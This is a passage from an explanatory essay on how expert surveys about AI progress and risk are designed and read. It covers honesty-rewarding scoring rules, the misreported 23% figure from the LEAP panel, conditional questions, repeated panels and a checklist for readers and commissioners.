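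ln(actual share / average predicted share),

so "yes" earns ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47, and "no" earns ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −0.22. (The average here is a geometric mean.) Respondents earn a further amount for accurate predictions.

This encourages honesty because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more popular than other people do, so they should expect it to be more common than the average prediction. The method protects unpopular views better than reciprocal scoring does, although part of the payment still goes to whoever guesses the distribution of opinion best. Respondents can also cheat. For example, a researcher who puts the risk at 2%, but knows from earlier surveys that worry is more common than colleagues assume, would do better to answer yes.

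Even if everyone is honest, neither method can detect an error that everyone shares. Dishonesty may not be a serious problem in an anonymous survey, since most AI researchers have no obvious reason to lie about extinction. Paying for honesty also won't improve the estimate of someone who has never thought about the question.

### The 23% that was not a probability

LEAP's first wave shows how easily a question about other people's opinions can go wrong. Panellists read three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average forecasts were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

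When Murphy and colleagues released the results on 10 November 2025, they wrote that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario, but the experts had forecast a share of votes, not a probability. The same paper also reports that 23% of experts expected AI to score at least 90% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, so a reader could easily lose track of what each figure meant.

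Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate likely to win 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of victory. One of the report's authors initially defended calling the figures probabilities and agreed only to add that the scenarios were the best match of three. The institute changed the wording after titotal took up the argument. By 2 December, the report stated that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

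The two quantities can be very different. Let p be the chance that progress is rapid, a the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share who will choose it if it isn't. Then

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Three invented panellists give the same answer for different reasons.

| | Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it is (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Expected share |
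|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Femi | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Gita | 50% | 40% | 6% | 23% |

Only Eva's answer equals the probability she gives to rapid progress, because she expects the panel to be unanimous and right. Femi thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects a fifth of the panel to see it anyway. Gita thinks it is as likely as not but expects most of her colleagues to miss it.

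The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises squared errors, so the best answer is the expected share. If it penalised the absolute size of the error instead, Eva's best answer would be 0%, because she thinks there is a 77% chance that nobody will choose "rapid".

Few people are likely to have done this arithmetic during the survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to forecast. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, has said he misread it. So the corrected report describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell from it which question the panellists thought they were answering.

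The institute had sensible reasons for asking this way. Experts in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, so a direct forecast might never be scored, whereas a forecast of how they will vote can be checked by counting the votes. Ezra Karger added that the format separates a stubborn panellist's own view from what the panel will think, and that the error doesn't greatly affect the report's five main findings. In titotal's view, it doesn't undermine the rest of the report either, since this was one of 18 questions. But it was also one of the few about AI progress in general, and the one whose result many readers would most want.

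Bouchard originally complained that the scenarios gave no slower option to people who expected much less progress than the slow one describes. Even in that scenario, AI writes songs as good as a major label's, handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and runs robots that load dishwashers in some homes. The report's author replied that the phrase "best matching" also covers slower worlds, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

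METR's 27-hour time horizons are evidence against Bouchard on software, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, and the robots are a separate matter. The complaint about the survey's design still stands. People tend to spread their answers across the options they see, so someone with no opinion may give each of three scenarios about a third. The institute could test this by giving half the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress. If the forecast for rapid progress fell sharply, the list of options would explain part of the 23%.

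The best fix, which titotal proposes, is to ask separate questions. Panellists would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then forecast which scenario the panel will choose most often, or how many members will agree if progress really is rapid. The first question shows what panellists believe, and the institute can score them on the second.

### Breaking a question into steps

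Asking separately about each step leading to an outcome, such as the arrival of human-level AI and what it then does, can show where people disagree. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a government can do little with a 20% forecast unless it also knows how the figure would change under different policies.

LEAP's ninth wave asked about many risks under particular scenarios, which allowed the Forecasting Research Institute to estimate part of the extra danger from rapid progress. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. To combine these into an overall risk, the institute would need the probability of each scenario, and it can't use the 23% from the first wave for that.

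Economic forecasts show how much researchers can learn from conditional questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists and AI experts forecast the American economy both overall and under different speeds of AI progress. The total variance of their forecasts, which measures how widely the possible values spread, splits into three parts.

| Source of the spread | Economic growth in 2030, all experts | Share of people in the labour force in 2050, AI experts |
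|---|---|---|
| Differences between the AI scenarios | 5% | 4% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario | 79% | 34% |
| Disagreement between forecasters within a scenario | 16% | 62% |

Learning how fast AI will progress would remove only about 5% of the spread in either forecast. The AI experts' labour force forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about how a given level of AI would affect employment. A survey about timelines alone would have missed this disagreement.

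Splitting a forecast into steps can multiply small errors. If catastrophe requires six steps and someone gives each an 80% chance, the total is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If each chance should have been 90%, the total is 53%, about twice as high. People may also forget that the steps are related. If AI has already seized control of one country's computers, it is more likely to succeed at the next step, so the later probabilities should be higher. A chain of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe, so a long, detailed chain can make the overall risk look too small.

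A simple check is to ask a random half of the sample for the overall probability directly and the other half for the probability of each step. If the step probabilities multiply to 2% and the direct answers average 15%, at least one method is producing bad estimates.

### Asking the same people again

When two surveys a year apart produce different results, people may have changed their minds or different people may have replied. Asking the same people twice removes the second explanation. It also measures change more precisely, because each person's habits, such as always giving high numbers, largely cancel out. For n people answering in each round, the standard error of the change is

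s × √(2(1 − ρ)/n),

where ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers. With two separate samples, ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.8, the standard error is 45% as large, and separate samples would need five times as many people to match it.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of LEAP's original questions for the first time. The question was about the impact of AI by 2040. The institute found a small rise among people who answered both times, so new members joining the panel can't explain it.

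However, people also leave panels. The first three waves of LEAP had 339 experts, and 231 answered the February 2026 wave. If those who lose interest in AI stop replying, the panel's average enthusiasm will rise even if nobody's opinion changes. Comparing only people who answered both times avoids this, but it can't show how the missing people's opinions changed. The panellists who stay may also become unusual, because after three years of regular forecasting they will have thought about AI far more than their colleagues have. Inviting some new members every year and comparing them with the old ones would measure that effect.

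Panels are more informative if people give a range instead of a single number. For many questions, LEAP asks for a middle estimate, a low one that the panellist thinks has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high one with a 25% chance of being too low. From these ranges, Murphy and colleagues estimate that 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people. If everyone agreed on a middle estimate, about half the variation would therefore remain. Repeating the calculation in later waves could show whether experts are converging and whether they are becoming more certain, which can happen even if they still disagree.

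### A short checklist

When reading a survey:

- Find the exact question, including the definition, the deadline and the answer format. Be wary of any number published without them.
- Check whether the number is a probability, a share of respondents or a forecast of what other people will say.
- Look for the list of people invited, the share who replied and any follow-up of those who didn't.
- Look for the mean, the median and the spread, and for the results of every wording the surveyors tried.
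- Treat a change since an earlier survey as real only if the question stayed the same and the respondents were the same or comparable.

When commissioning one:

- Have people from each group you plan to survey think aloud through the draft, then ask them to explain the questions back to you.
- Assign at least two wordings at random, and promise in advance to publish both results.
- Ask what people believe before asking what others will say, and report the two separately.
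- Ask for the total risk as well as the steps that lead to it.
- Include some questions that events will settle within a year or two.
- Set aside money for following up people who don't reply and for questioning the same respondents again.
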